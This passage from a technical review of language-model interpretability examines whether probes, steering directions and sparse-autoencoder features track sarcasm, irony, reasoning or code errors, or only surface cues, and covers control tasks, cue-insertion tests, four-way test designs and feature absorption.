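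The features selected for English pragmatics had an average confidence of 0.79, compared with 0.82 for syntax and 0.78 for semantics. The average for Chinese pragmatics was 0.70. These averages are probably too high, because the features were chosen for their high scores on the same sentences used to calculate the averages. With so many features to choose from and only 50 pairs, some would score well by luck.

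The second index, Feature Intervention Confidence, measures the effect of steering. The researchers set a feature's strength to 10 or to 0 and used GPT-4o to judge whether the phenomenon became more or less prominent in the output. They compared the results with those for random features from the same layer and combined the two improvements in another harmonic mean. Setting the politeness feature to 10 made the output more polite in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for random features. Setting it to 0 made the output less polite in 44 per cent, compared with 20 per cent. The index for politeness was 46.9 out of 100, the highest they report.

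This politeness feature is in the model's last layer, so no later layer can use it to compute how polite a conversation should be. It can affect the output only by changing the scores of words such as "please", which means the result is about polite wording.

For simile, the index was 6.9. Raising the feature worked better than raising random ones (72 compared with 52 per cent), but setting it to zero removed similes slightly less often than the random controls did (48 compared with 52 per cent). The index is positive only because it replaces a negative effect with half its absolute value. An ablation that clearly backfired would therefore score higher than one that did nothing, so a low positive score is not evidence that a feature matters.

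One small experiment on metaphor comes closer to what understanding irony would require. Jing and colleagues gave the model a sentence that used fire as a metaphor for the sun without mentioning the sun. At layer 6, the SAE feature for fire was active and the one for the sun was not. By layer 15, the fire feature had weakened and the sun feature had become active. This is only one example, and the sentence may have contained other words associated with the sun, but the same method could be used on irony. For "Nice parking", the equivalent result would be a feature for bad parking that becomes active in the later layers.

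Minimal pairs would be harder to write for irony. The researchers' rules require an edit that removes the phenomenon and keeps the meaning, but deleting a word from an ironic remark often can't do this. Changing an ironic "nice" to "terrible" preserves what the speaker means but reverses the sentiment of the words.

### Steering towards irony and sarcasm in six languages

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, tried to make models produce irony and sarcasm, along with metaphor and idiom. They used four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and texts in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. Their sarcasm data covered only English, Chinese, Bengali and Italian.

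For each language and category, the researchers took up to 500 examples that people had labelled as figurative and the same number of literal image captions. They computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last token and scaled it to length 1 to get the steering direction. They then gave the model a new caption with an instruction to continue the sentence. As the model processed this prompt, they rescaled the direction to the length of a typical activation at one layer and added it to every token's activation at that layer.

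DeepSeek-v4-flash, another language model, judged whether each continuation contained the intended kind of figurative language. A person who could not see its verdicts checked 800 English and Chinese outputs and agreed with it on 93.5 per cent. These are the results for directions used in their own language, followed by the average gain when the direction came from a different language:

| Category | Qwen3 8B, English | Qwen3 8B, Chinese | Significant gains, all models, same language | Average gain, different language |
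|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 35.2% → 64.8% | 52.4% → 89.6% | 21 of 24 | 17.2 points |
| Idiom | 5.2% → 19.4% | 6.0% → 12.8% | 20 of 24 | 5.6 points |
| Irony | 0.2% → 2.8% | 0.2% → 5.8% | 14 of 24 | 5.1 points |
| Sarcasm | 0.4% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 3.8% | 6 of 16 | 1.0 point |

Steering towards irony works to some extent, and the irony direction transfers between languages almost as well as the idiom direction. Steering towards sarcasm hardly works. In English, Qwen3 8B produced two sarcastic continuations out of 500 prompts with steering and two without.

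The models may still have a direction for sarcasm despite the failure on this task, because a caption about a kitchen or a baseball game gives them no target or reason for mockery. Liu and colleagues note that conversations would allow a fuller test. When steering did produce irony, the model sometimes had to make up a grievance first. In one case, the caption described a woman talking on the phone next to a gold coffee mug. Steered with a direction from Chinese irony, the Ministral model continued the caption in English with someone saying "Oh, you're already on speaker? Great", and then complaining about a colleague's supposedly urgent request.

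The successes are also hard to interpret, because the two groups of examples differ in much more than irony. Datasets of ironic and sarcastic text usually come from social media, where people express opinions and address one another, whereas image captions only describe a scene. The difference between their mean activations would therefore also reflect opinion, complaint and conversational style, and steering along it could make the model complain more but be ironic only sometimes.

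The researchers recognised this problem and tried replacing the captions with literal examples from the figurative datasets. The average gains stayed positive but varied between categories. In another check, the researchers steered with averages of directions for the wrong categories, such as metaphor and idiom when the target was irony. This also raised the target category's rate on average, so part of the effect is not specific to one kind of figurative language.

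Liu and colleagues conclude that the directions work in other languages because languages share part of the representation of figurative language. They split each language's direction into a part along the average of the other languages' directions and a remainder. The average did at least as well as the language's own direction in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language, and the remainder did worse than the full direction in all 24. But the literal examples were captions in every language, so the shared part may also partly reflect the difference between captions and other text.

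The judge's mistakes also matter for sarcasm, because an average gain of one percentage point is five outputs in 500. The judge rarely called unsteered text sarcastic, so it rarely mistakes ordinary captions for sarcasm, but it might make that mistake more often with steered text that sounds irritated.

### Several directions for rhetorical questions

Rhetorical questions resemble irony in that their form differs from their purpose. "Who would ever agree with this?" is phrased as a request for information but meant as criticism. Yao and colleagues compared probes for rhetorical questions in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit.

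Trained probes reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on new questions from Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on those from Reddit. When the researchers applied a probe trained on one source to the other, it scored about 0.7 to 0.8. From these results alone, they could reasonably have reported a general direction for rhetorical questions.

However, the cosine similarity between directions from the two sources was only about 0.2 to 0.4, and the overlap between their top-ranked questions was often below 0.2. Overlap here is the number of questions in both probes' top fifths divided by the number in at least one. For the 484 Reddit test questions, an overlap of 0.2 means that the two groups of 97 share about 32 questions, compared with about 19 for two random groups of that size. The probes agreed more about which questions were genuine requests for information, with overlaps of about 0.3 to 0.4 at that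 end of the ranking.

The two directions ranked different Reddit passages highest. The top passage for the direction learned from Reddit was an argument against human self-importance, built around questions such as "Who but us cares?" The top passage for the direction learned from Twitter was a paragraph of legal advice that ended in a joke about drinking. The Reddit direction ranked that paragraph 230th. The Twitter direction's second-ranked passage was a series of sincere questions about visiting rights. The annotators had labelled these as requests for information, so the direction evidently responded more to the form of the questions than to their purpose.

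Length may be another cue. The top 1 per cent of passages averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit direction and 126 for the Twitter direction. Yao and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the Reddit direction responds more to extended argument. But all Reddit passages averaged only 58.5 tokens, so both directions respond more to long passages.

Some of the disagreement could be noise, since the Reddit probes had only 384 training examples. Training two probes on separate halves of the same dataset would show how much their directions differ even when the data come from one source. The choice of method also matters. Even within one dataset, the top fifths chosen by a trained probe and by a difference of means had an overlap of only about 0.25.

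Sarcasm seems at least as likely as rhetorical questions to involve several directions, because rhetorical questions share a grammatical form, whereas sarcastic remarks can be compliments, thanks, questions or plain statements. A probe trained on sarcastic product reviews might respond to exaggerated praise, and one trained on sarcastic political arguments might respond to contempt. Each could score 0.75 on the other's data even if neither represents what makes a remark sarcastic.

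### Sentiment

Sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative, is the most obvious property that such a probe could be using instead. If sarcastic texts are mostly complaints, a direction for negative sentiment will partly separate them from other texts. Suppose 70 per cent of the sarcastic examples in a dataset are negative and 30 per cent of the others are. A classifier that knew only whether each text was negative would have an AUROC of

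0.7 × 0.7 + ½(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.70

where the second term counts ties as half. This is as good as some of the transferred probes for rhetorical questions, and the classifier would know nothing about sarcasm.

There is good evidence that language models have a direction for sentiment. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) found one in GPT-2 and other small models from the same period, using short film reviews containing 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. The direction also separated positive from negative words in ordinary web text. When they removed it at every token, accuracy at classifying real film reviews fell from 100 to 62 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 per cent, so the models had stored part of a phrase's sentiment at the punctuation after it.

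The direction reflects more than the dictionary meaning of words. In "You never fail", the activation at "fail" was negative in the first layers of GPT-2 Small and became positive in later ones. The sign changed between the early and late layers in at least 96 per cent of 27 such examples. Sarcasm requires a similar reversal, and one could easily make the same measurement on "great" in a sarcastic remark. But negation follows a fixed rule and has a marker, such as "never" or "don't", while the model has to infer the reversal in "Nice parking" from the situation.

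If a model did represent both the sentiment of the words and the attitude of the speaker, a feature could detect irony by comparing them. Let w be 1 for positive wording and −1 for negative wording, and let s be the speaker's attitude on the same scale:

| Remark | w | s | w − s |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great, it's working again", said with relief | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Great, it's broken again" | 1 | −1 | 2 |
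| "This soup is awful", said in disgust | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| "This soup is awful", said over a third bowl | −1 | 1 | −2 |

A feature that computes w − s and activates above 1 would detect the sarcastic "great" and miss the affectionate insult, which is also ironic but has the lowest value of all. Different weights would not help. For any weights a and b, the two ironic remarks have the values a − b and b − a, which add up to zero. The values of the two sincere remarks also add up to zero, so the ironic remarks can't both be above a threshold while the sincere ones are below it.

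Linear probes and single SAE features both have this limitation, because each compares one weighted sum with a threshold. The model would first have to compute the mismatch to represent irony in general along one direction. Otherwise, a feature could cover at most one kind of irony, such as positive words from a speaker with a negative attitude. Sonnet's feature for mock praise fits that description, though nobody appears to have tested whether it works this way.

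### Do models use such features to understand sarcasm?

Most research on sarcasm in language models concerns how well they detect it. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work on prompting, including the 2024 benchmark SarcasmBench. On its six datasets, the large language models of the time did worse than smaller models trained specifically for the task, and showing them examples with answers helped more than asking them to reason step by step. Newer models may well do better. Other projects, such as *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025), build detection systems from language-model agents. Accuracy alone does not show which internal features a model used or whether it relied on stock phrases.

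There is very little direct evidence about how models process sarcasm internally. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which removing a feature or direction for sarcasm made a model take sarcastic remarks literally. Liu and colleagues used steering to study the sarcasm a model writes, but a model may use different features to recognize sarcasm in what it reads. Yao and colleagues report that steering along their probes' directions changed how rhetorical the output was, but they describe the experiments as preliminary and call for more systematic ones.

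To test whether a candidate feature contributes to understanding sarcasm, researchers could give a model a short story in which a colleague arrives an hour late and someone says "Good of you to join us". They would ablate the feature while the model processes the remark, then ask whether the speaker is pleased. If the feature matters, the model should become more likely to answer yes. It should still answer correctly when asked how late the colleague was, since losing that fact would also make the remark look sincere. It should also still identify the speaker as annoyed when the remark is "You're an hour late, and I'm not happy about it". If it failed there too, the feature would be more likely to represent negative attitudes than sarcasm.

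## How can one tell a feature for a property from a feature for its surface cues?

Sarcastic remarks often contain "oh, great", faulty programs often end in an error message, and people in doubt often write "I'm not sure". A feature that responds only to such cues can still separate texts with the property from texts without it, because the cue and the property usually occur together. To find out which one a feature responds to, researchers have to add the cue to texts that lack the property and remove it from texts that have the property.

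### Control tasks for probes

An older version of this problem concerns probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model's activations or the probe's own ability to memorise. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also made up a control task with the same words and the same 45 tags, but gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept in every sentence, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb everywhere. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

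A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer, which can learn more complicated rules, scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the more complex one. The complex probe could have got nearly all its accuracy from memorising words, so its score on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

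*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's success on random labels is due to the probe alone. The activations contribute too, since a probe can't memorise a tag for each word unless the activations identify the word. Control tasks are still used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes.

Newer controls test for a particular suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position.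 The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of the control probes by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5 7B, so they detected more than position. An equivalent control for a sarcasm probe would shuffle the labels "sarcastic" and "sincere" among texts that contain the same stock phrase.

### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

The most systematic test of whether SAE features track surface cues examined features for reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and several research groups have looked for features that represent the reasoning itself. They often used contrastive selection, which picks the features whose activity differs most between reasoning text and other text. But written reasoning is full of words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature for one of those words could be selected instead. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify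 Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features by this method and then tried to show that each one responded to something other than reasoning.

They took 1,000 passages of 64 tokens from written reasoning about hard mathematics problems and another 1,000 from general web text. For each SAE feature, they recorded the strongest activation in each passage and used Cohen's d to measure how much these values differed between the two kinds of text. The 100 features with the highest d were the candidates. They repeated this with a second collection of reasoning, on general questions, and across six models, several layers and two other ways of ranking features, for 22 configurations in total. In the 14 main ones, the candidates' average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they did separate the two kinds of text. With the first collection, some of that difference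 may come from the subject, since all the reasoning was about mathematics and the web text was general.

The next step was to insert cues. For each candidate, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens on which it was strongest in the reasoning text. They then put three of these tokens into each of 500 web passages, at the start, at scattered points or in place of other words. Other versions inserted pairs or triples of neighbouring tokens, or tokens together with the words that usually come before them. They measured the effect with Cohen's d again, this time between altered and unaltered passages, and kept the largest effect from eight versions. These are the shares of candidates that responded, across the layers and datasets tested:

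| Model | Large effect (d of at least 0.8) | Any effect (d of at least 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

The paper's headline figure is that 45 to 90 per cent of candidates in its 14 main configurations responded to inserted tokens, counting any effect as a response. Including the other eight configurations, among them the two alternative rankings, widens the range to 43 to 96 per cent.

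An effect of 0.2 is small. If strengths followed a normal distribution, a feature with that effect would separate altered passages from unaltered ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, compared with 0.71 for an effect of 0.8. There is therefore strong evidence that many of the candidate features in Gemma 3 respond to individual words, but only weak evidence for nearly all of those in Gemma 2.

The activation strengths support the same conclusion. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the candidates' average strength was 417 on web text, 550 after the insertions and 558 on mathematical reasoning. Inserting a few tokens therefore closed 94 per cent of the gap between the averages, but a handful of very active features dominate those averages. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so for a typical feature the insertions closed only about a third of the gap. A comparison with three random words would also help, because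 any insertion disturbs a passage.

### Searching for counterexamples

A candidate that doesn't respond to inserted tokens might be responding to reasoning, or to a style of writing that three tokens can't reproduce. Ma and colleagues gave up to 20 of these candidates from each configuration to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For each candidate, Gemini received passages that activated the feature, with the feature's activation strength at every token, and proposed a description of what the feature detects. It then wrote five passages that fitted the description but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of strongly activating passages that were meant to keep the reasoning and change the wording.

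A passage without reasoning counted against the feature if it activated the feature at more than half the highest strength seen on reasoning text, and a paraphrase did if the strength stayed below 5 per cent of that maximum. The search ended after ten rounds, or earlier if Gemini had found three counterexamples of each kind.

Feature 1123 in Gemma 3 4B is an example. It was active on a passage that began "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers" and went on to work out how many stickers Jane had left. It was inactive on a paraphrase that did the same subtraction without the first-person narrator, but strongly active on first-person accounts of filtering a water supply and restocking a break room. Gemini's final description of the feature was a style of first-person narration with words such as "first", "effectively" and "thoroughly".

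Ma and colleagues examined 248 features this way in their main experiments and another 126 in the appendices, and none met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

### Why sparsity might favour the cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why an SAE might favour cues. Suppose that the activation on a piece of reasoning has two parts:

h = av₁ + bg

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that appears in all reasoning, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The random vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1, so b sets the size of the varying part.

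The SAE has one unit for each of the k perpendicular directions, and the units' strengths minimise the squared error plus λ times their total size. As in the earlier example of shrinkage, this moves each strength towards zero by λ/2, and any strength smaller than λ/2 becomes zero.

The cue survives this easily. If a = b and λ/b = 0.2, its strength falls from b to 0.9b, which keeps 81 per cent of its squared size. The varied part consists of many small pieces, each with a typical size of b/√(k − 1), and most of them may fall below the cut-off. Ma and colleagues prove that the share of its squared size that the SAE recovers is, on average, at most

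Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The quantity u is the cut-off divided by the typical size of a piece. With λ/b = 0.2:

| Directions in the varied part | Typical size of a piece | u | Upper bound Ψ(u) | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10b | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 900 | 0.03b | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

With 900 directions, the SAE keeps a piece only if it is at least three times its typical size. The SAE therefore loses almost all of the varied part, even though that part's total size is the same as before.

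Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the K largest strengths. If K is 10 and there are 900 directions, the SAE recovers at most 19 per cent of the varied part.

The model is very simplified in that it gives the SAE the correct directions instead of having it learn them, and it treats the varied part as pure noise, with every direction equally likely. Real reasoning presumably has more structure. If a geometry proof produced a few large pieces instead of hundreds of small ones, an SAE could keep them.

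The result shows only that sparsity favours what is constant over what varies. Whether the constant part is a stock phrase or the property itself remains open, because the theoretical model assumes that the cue is the only thing all reasoning has in common. If a language model had a direction for "this step revises an earlier one", active whatever the wording, that direction could replace v₁ and the SAE would keep it just as easily. Ma and colleagues present the theory only as a motivation for their experiments.

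### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, reported features for reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, an open-weight model trained to reason at length. They compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words that were much more common in the reasoning and seemed to mark doubt, reflection or a change of approach. They then ranked SAE features by how much of their activity fell within a few tokens of these words, favouring features active around many of the ten. From the top 200, they picked 46 by hand as features for uncertainty, exploration and reflection.

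A method that starts from cue words will find features connected with cue words, so the case for these 46 features depends on other evidence, including steering experiments. Galichin and colleagues added individual features at twice their maximum observed activation while the model worked on three benchmarks. With feature 61104, accuracy rose from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), from 93.2 to 95.0 per cent on MATH-500 and from 50 to 53 per cent on GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions). Of the seven features with full results, six improved all three scores.

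The gains are less certain than that consistency suggests. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is four problems. All the features were compared with the same unsteered run, and if that run's score was a little low by chance, every feature would look helpful. Galichin and colleagues had also chosen most of these features based on how steering them affected results on MATH-500.

Even a real improvement in scores would not show what a feature represents. A feature that only made the model write "wait" more often could raise its scores, because a model that has written "wait" may then check its work. Ma and colleagues make this point and cite earlier work in which simple changes to the wording improved scores on the same benchmarks. In their small steering experiment on Gemma 3 12B, steering with three candidate features lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 37.9 per cent to 13.6,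 20.2 and 33.3 per cent. They describe the effects as minimal changes or degradations, but 13.6 per cent is far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. Such strong steering probably damaged the output so badly that the model often gave no usable answer.

Strong steering can also create an effect that the feature does not have in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested the unknown-entity feature that makes Gemma 2 2B decline to answer questions. Steering worked as reported, but when they set the feature to values it takes on natural prompts, the model declined hardly more often than it did without steering.

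Galichin and colleagues get better evidence by comparing models. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, then continued its training on different combinations of model and text. They counted a feature as present if the SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. None of the 46 features was present with the base model and ordinary text, and only 4 per cent were present with the base model and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. With the reasoning model and the same reasoning text, the share was 51 or 60 per cent, depending on the order of training.

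This counts against the features simply detecting words on the page, because the base model was reading the same words. But the features could still be tied to cues in another way. The reasoning model has learned to write "wait" at certain points, so it may have features that activate when it is about to write the word, which the base model would not need. Galichin and colleagues also acknowledge that the cosine test can miss a feature whose direction rotated during training.

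Ma and colleagues included Galichin's SAE in their experiments, but they used Cohen's d to choose 100 candidate features from it instead of retesting the 46 features. Their results are evidence against contrastive selection as a way to find reasoning features, but only indirect evidence against those 46.

Some of their counterexamples are also debatable. One passage that was supposed to contain no reasoning has a narrator working out whether a car's tyres need air and which one looks low. A feature for planning or working something out should respond to it. Some paraphrases lose the reasoning they were supposed to keep. In one of the original passages for feature 1123, the narrator considers which areas of AI have advanced most, but the paraphrase gives only the conclusion that generative AI is advancing rapidly. The rules for accepting a counterexample depend only on how strongly the feature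 activates, so they would not catch either problem.

The search can also reject a fairly good feature. If failures were independent, a feature that missed one paraphrase in ten would miss at least three in about 89 per cent of searches with ten rounds of five paraphrases. But most features seem to have done much worse than that. The median search lasted two rounds among the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues report a length.

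A feature may also miss a paraphrase because of how the SAE is designed. If the SAE keeps only the K largest strengths, a feature can drop out because others have become slightly stronger. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives examples in which a feature ranked 128th on a sentence, just high enough to be kept, but only between 134th and 223rd on a paraphrase.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual features chosen by contrastive selection. A feature that responded partly to a cue and partly to reasoning would not count as a reasoning feature under their definition. They also leave open whether models represent reasoning across many features at once.

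### Four kinds of text instead of two

A search for counterexamples shows that a feature can fail, but not how often. To measure the failure rate, researchers need a fixed set of texts that includes all four combinations of property and cue (each present or absent).

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested whether features for reasoning respond to the reasoning itself or to its cue words. On Qwen3.5 9B, they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that encode the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens, and compared them with SAEs that encode one token at a time. They looked for features for five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking (revising a plan after meeting an obstacle). After choosing a feature and a threshold for each kind, they had a language model rewrite 100 new passages in two ways. One version kept the reasoning but removed the cue words,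 and the other kept cue words but removed the reasoning.

A feature from one of the passage-level SAEs was active on 66 per cent of the backtracking passages without cues, while the features from two token-level SAEs were active on less than 5 per cent. The test somewhat disadvantages the token-level features, because Wang and colleagues based the rewrites on the words that activated them.

The overall scores are more modest. Each is the average of the share of reasoning passages without cues that activated the features and the share of cue-only passages that did not. The token-level SAEs scored 46.6 and 25.9 per cent, and three versions of a passage-level SAE scored between 59.2 and 64.0 per cent. A feature that was never active would score 50 per cent, since it would be wrong on every reasoning passage and right on every cue-only passage.

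The same design would suit a sarcasm feature. Take "oh, great" as the suspected cue:

| | With "oh, great" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | "Oh, great, another delay." | "I do love sleeping on airport floors." |
| Sincere | "Oh, great, you found my keys!" | "The flight is late again and I'm tired." |

Suppose that researchers collect 200 texts of each kind and record how often a feature is active. The figures for these four features are invented:

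| Feature | Sarcastic, with phrase | Sarcastic, without | Sincere, with phrase | Sincere, without | What it seems to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 10% | 5% | Sarcasm, or something else that goes with it |
| B | 90% | 8% | 88% | 5% | The phrase |
| C | 90% | 10% | 12% | 5% | Sarcastic uses of the phrase |
| D | 90% | 50% | 48% | 8% | Sarcasm and the phrase, separately |

All four features are active on 90 per cent of sarcastic texts with the phrase and on 5 to 8 per cent of sincere texts without it. If a study compared only those two groups, all four would look like equally good sarcasm features.

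An ordinary dataset is not much better. If 80 per cent of its sarcastic texts contain the phrase and 5 per cent of its sincere ones do, feature B would be active on

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 8 = 73.6 per cent of the sarcastic texts

and on about 9 per cent of the sincere ones. With equal numbers of each, its precision would be 89 per cent, although it knows nothing about sarcasm.

A single figure for the effect of sarcasm can hide a feature's dependence on a particular phrase. Averaged over texts with and without the phrase, sarcasm raises the activity of both features C and D by about 42 percentage points. D's activity rises by 42 points whether or not the phrase is present, but C's rises by 78 points with the phrase and only 5 without it, so C would miss nearly all sarcasm that is worded differently.

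The threshold for counting a feature as active can change which of these patterns it appears to show. Suppose a feature's strength is 1 for the phrase alone, 1 for sarcasm alone and 2 for both. With a threshold of 1.5, it counts as active only on sarcastic texts with the phrase, so it looks like C. With a threshold of 0.5, it counts as active on everything except sincere texts without the phrase. Researchers should therefore check a feature's average strength as well as how often it is active.

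Whether a pattern is a failure depends on the label. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, argues that a test has to suit what the label means. A feature for a grammatical contrast should keep tracking that contrast when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not stay active when another word replaces it. C fails under the label "sarcasm", which implies that the wording shouldn't matter, but passes under the label "sarcastic uses of 'oh, great'".

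Feature A has passed only the test for this one phrase. It could still be responding to annoyance, exaggeration or another stock phrase, so each suspected cue needs its own comparison. The sincere texts should include many complaints, because otherwise a feature for negative sentiment would produce the same pattern as A. They should also come from more than one source, because the rhetorical-question probes trained on Twitter and on Reddit ranked the same texts very differently.

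The strictest comparison puts the same remark after two different stories. "Oh, great, you've brought your guitar" can follow a story in which the host begged for music or one in which the host begged for quiet. If a sarcasm feature is stronger on the remark after the second story, the wording of the remark can't be the reason. The mood of the story could still explain the difference, so researchers should also end both stories with "You've brought your guitar" and check that the difference is smaller there.

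If a feature still seems to track sarcasm rather than its surface cues, it would be worth searching for new texts that make it respond wrongly. People who can't see the feature's activity should judge whether each text is sarcastic, and the researchers should report how many of these attempts failed and how many succeeded.

### Silent bugs and unanswerable questions

For the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the suspected cue is an error message, or the expectation of one, which the test with an English typo did not rule out. The four kinds of program could be:

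| | Leads to an error message | Runs without one |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | `add` uses a misspelt variable | `add` returns `left - right` |
| Correct | `square_root` rejects a negative number, as intended | `subtract` returns `left - right` |

The two programs on the right have identical bodies and differ only in the function's name, so the form of the code can't explain a difference in the feature's strength between them. If the feature's average strength were 8 on the misspelt variable, 7 on the rejected number and less than 1 on both silent programs (these figures are invented), that would mean it responds to error messages. If it were strong on both faulty programs and weak on both correct ones, that would be good evidence that it detects a mismatch between what the code does and the function's name. Researchers would need many such pairs, with different faults, and would have to measure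 the feature before any error message appears in the text.

For uncertainty, the property is that the model can't answer a question, and the cue is doubtful wording in the question. "I may have this muddled, but is there perhaps a city that is France's capital?" is an easy question with hedged wording. "Where was Leo Barnhorst born?" is worded plainly, but Gemma 2 2B got it wrong. A feature that is active on the first question and not on the second responds to the wording. A feature with the opposite pattern might respond to the model's inability to answer or just to the obscurity of the name, so the plain questions should include some about little-known facts about famous people.

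Researchers have to fill in the rows of this test separately for each model, because a larger model may know where Barnhorst was born when a smaller one doesn't. Sarcasm labels, by contrast, are the same for every model. To decide which questions a model can't answer, researchers would have to let it attempt each one several times.

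## Is a single sparse feature the right unit for such a property?

Tests like these start from one candidate feature and measure what it responds to. But a second SAE trained on the same model may lack that feature, or may have several narrower ones instead. "The bug feature" would then be partly a product of the SAE's training, and tests of it would reveal less about the model than they seem to.

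### Splitting and absorption

A large SAE often has several narrow features where a small one has a single broad feature, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an example from a search for features in Gemma 2 2B that mark the first letter of a word. One SAE had two features for L, one active on tokens that start with "l" and the other on tokens that start with "L".

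Splitting lowers the sensitivity of each feature, but not necessarily that of the set. Suppose a small SAE has a sarcasm feature active on 80 per cent of sarcastic remarks. In a larger SAE, separate features for mock praise, mock thanks, sarcastic complaints and deadpan remarks might cover 30, 20, 20 and 10 per cent. Someone who tested only the mock-praise feature would think the SAE missed most sarcasm, although the four features together cover as much as before. To find such sets, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the most useful SAE feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of the split. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same criterion.

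Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a feature, number 6510, that seemed to mark words starting with S and had an F1 of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", but a different feature, number 1085, whose top-activating examples were all forms of "short", was active there. The direction of feature 1085 had a small component along the direction of a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth as large as that of feature 6510. But it was about five times as strong on "short" as feature 6510 was on other words, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Ablating feature 1085 damaged the model's ability to give the first letter of "short", but ablating only the part of it outside the probe's direction had no significant effect. Feature 1085 was therefore supplying the first-letter information for "short" in place of feature 6510.

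The sparsity penalty rewards this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation on "short" is s + w. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

- with two units, at strength 1 along s and 1 along w, a total activity of 2
- with one unit along (s + w)/√2, at strength √2, a total activity of 1.41

Both reconstructions are perfect, so the second has the lower loss. The second works because "short" always starts with S, and it would work for any property that always occurs with a broader one. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data in which one property was present in 25 per cent of inputs and a second in 5 per cent, always together with the first. The unit for the first property did not activate when the second was present, so it missed a fifth of its cases. When the two properties occurred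 independently, the SAE recovered both correctly.

Division by zero is always an error, so a feature for division by zero could absorb that case from a general feature for faulty code. Sonnet's code-error feature was active on `1 / 0`, so it had not lost that case. But it came from the smallest of the three SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger SAEs and in SAEs with fewer active features per token. Absorption might also help explain why many new song titles activated neither the known-entity nor the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B.

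Top-activating examples can't reveal these gaps because they include only texts on which the feature is active. Combining the feature with others of similar meaning may not fill the gaps, because the label "the word 'short'" doesn't indicate that a feature also carries information about the first letter S. Absorption can also make ablation results misleading, since removing the general feature has no effect on a text where it was already inactive, even if the model is using the property there. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones, and no SAE feature matched the linear probe at identifying first letters.

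### Other sizes and other seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough SAE would find the model's true list of features, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further.

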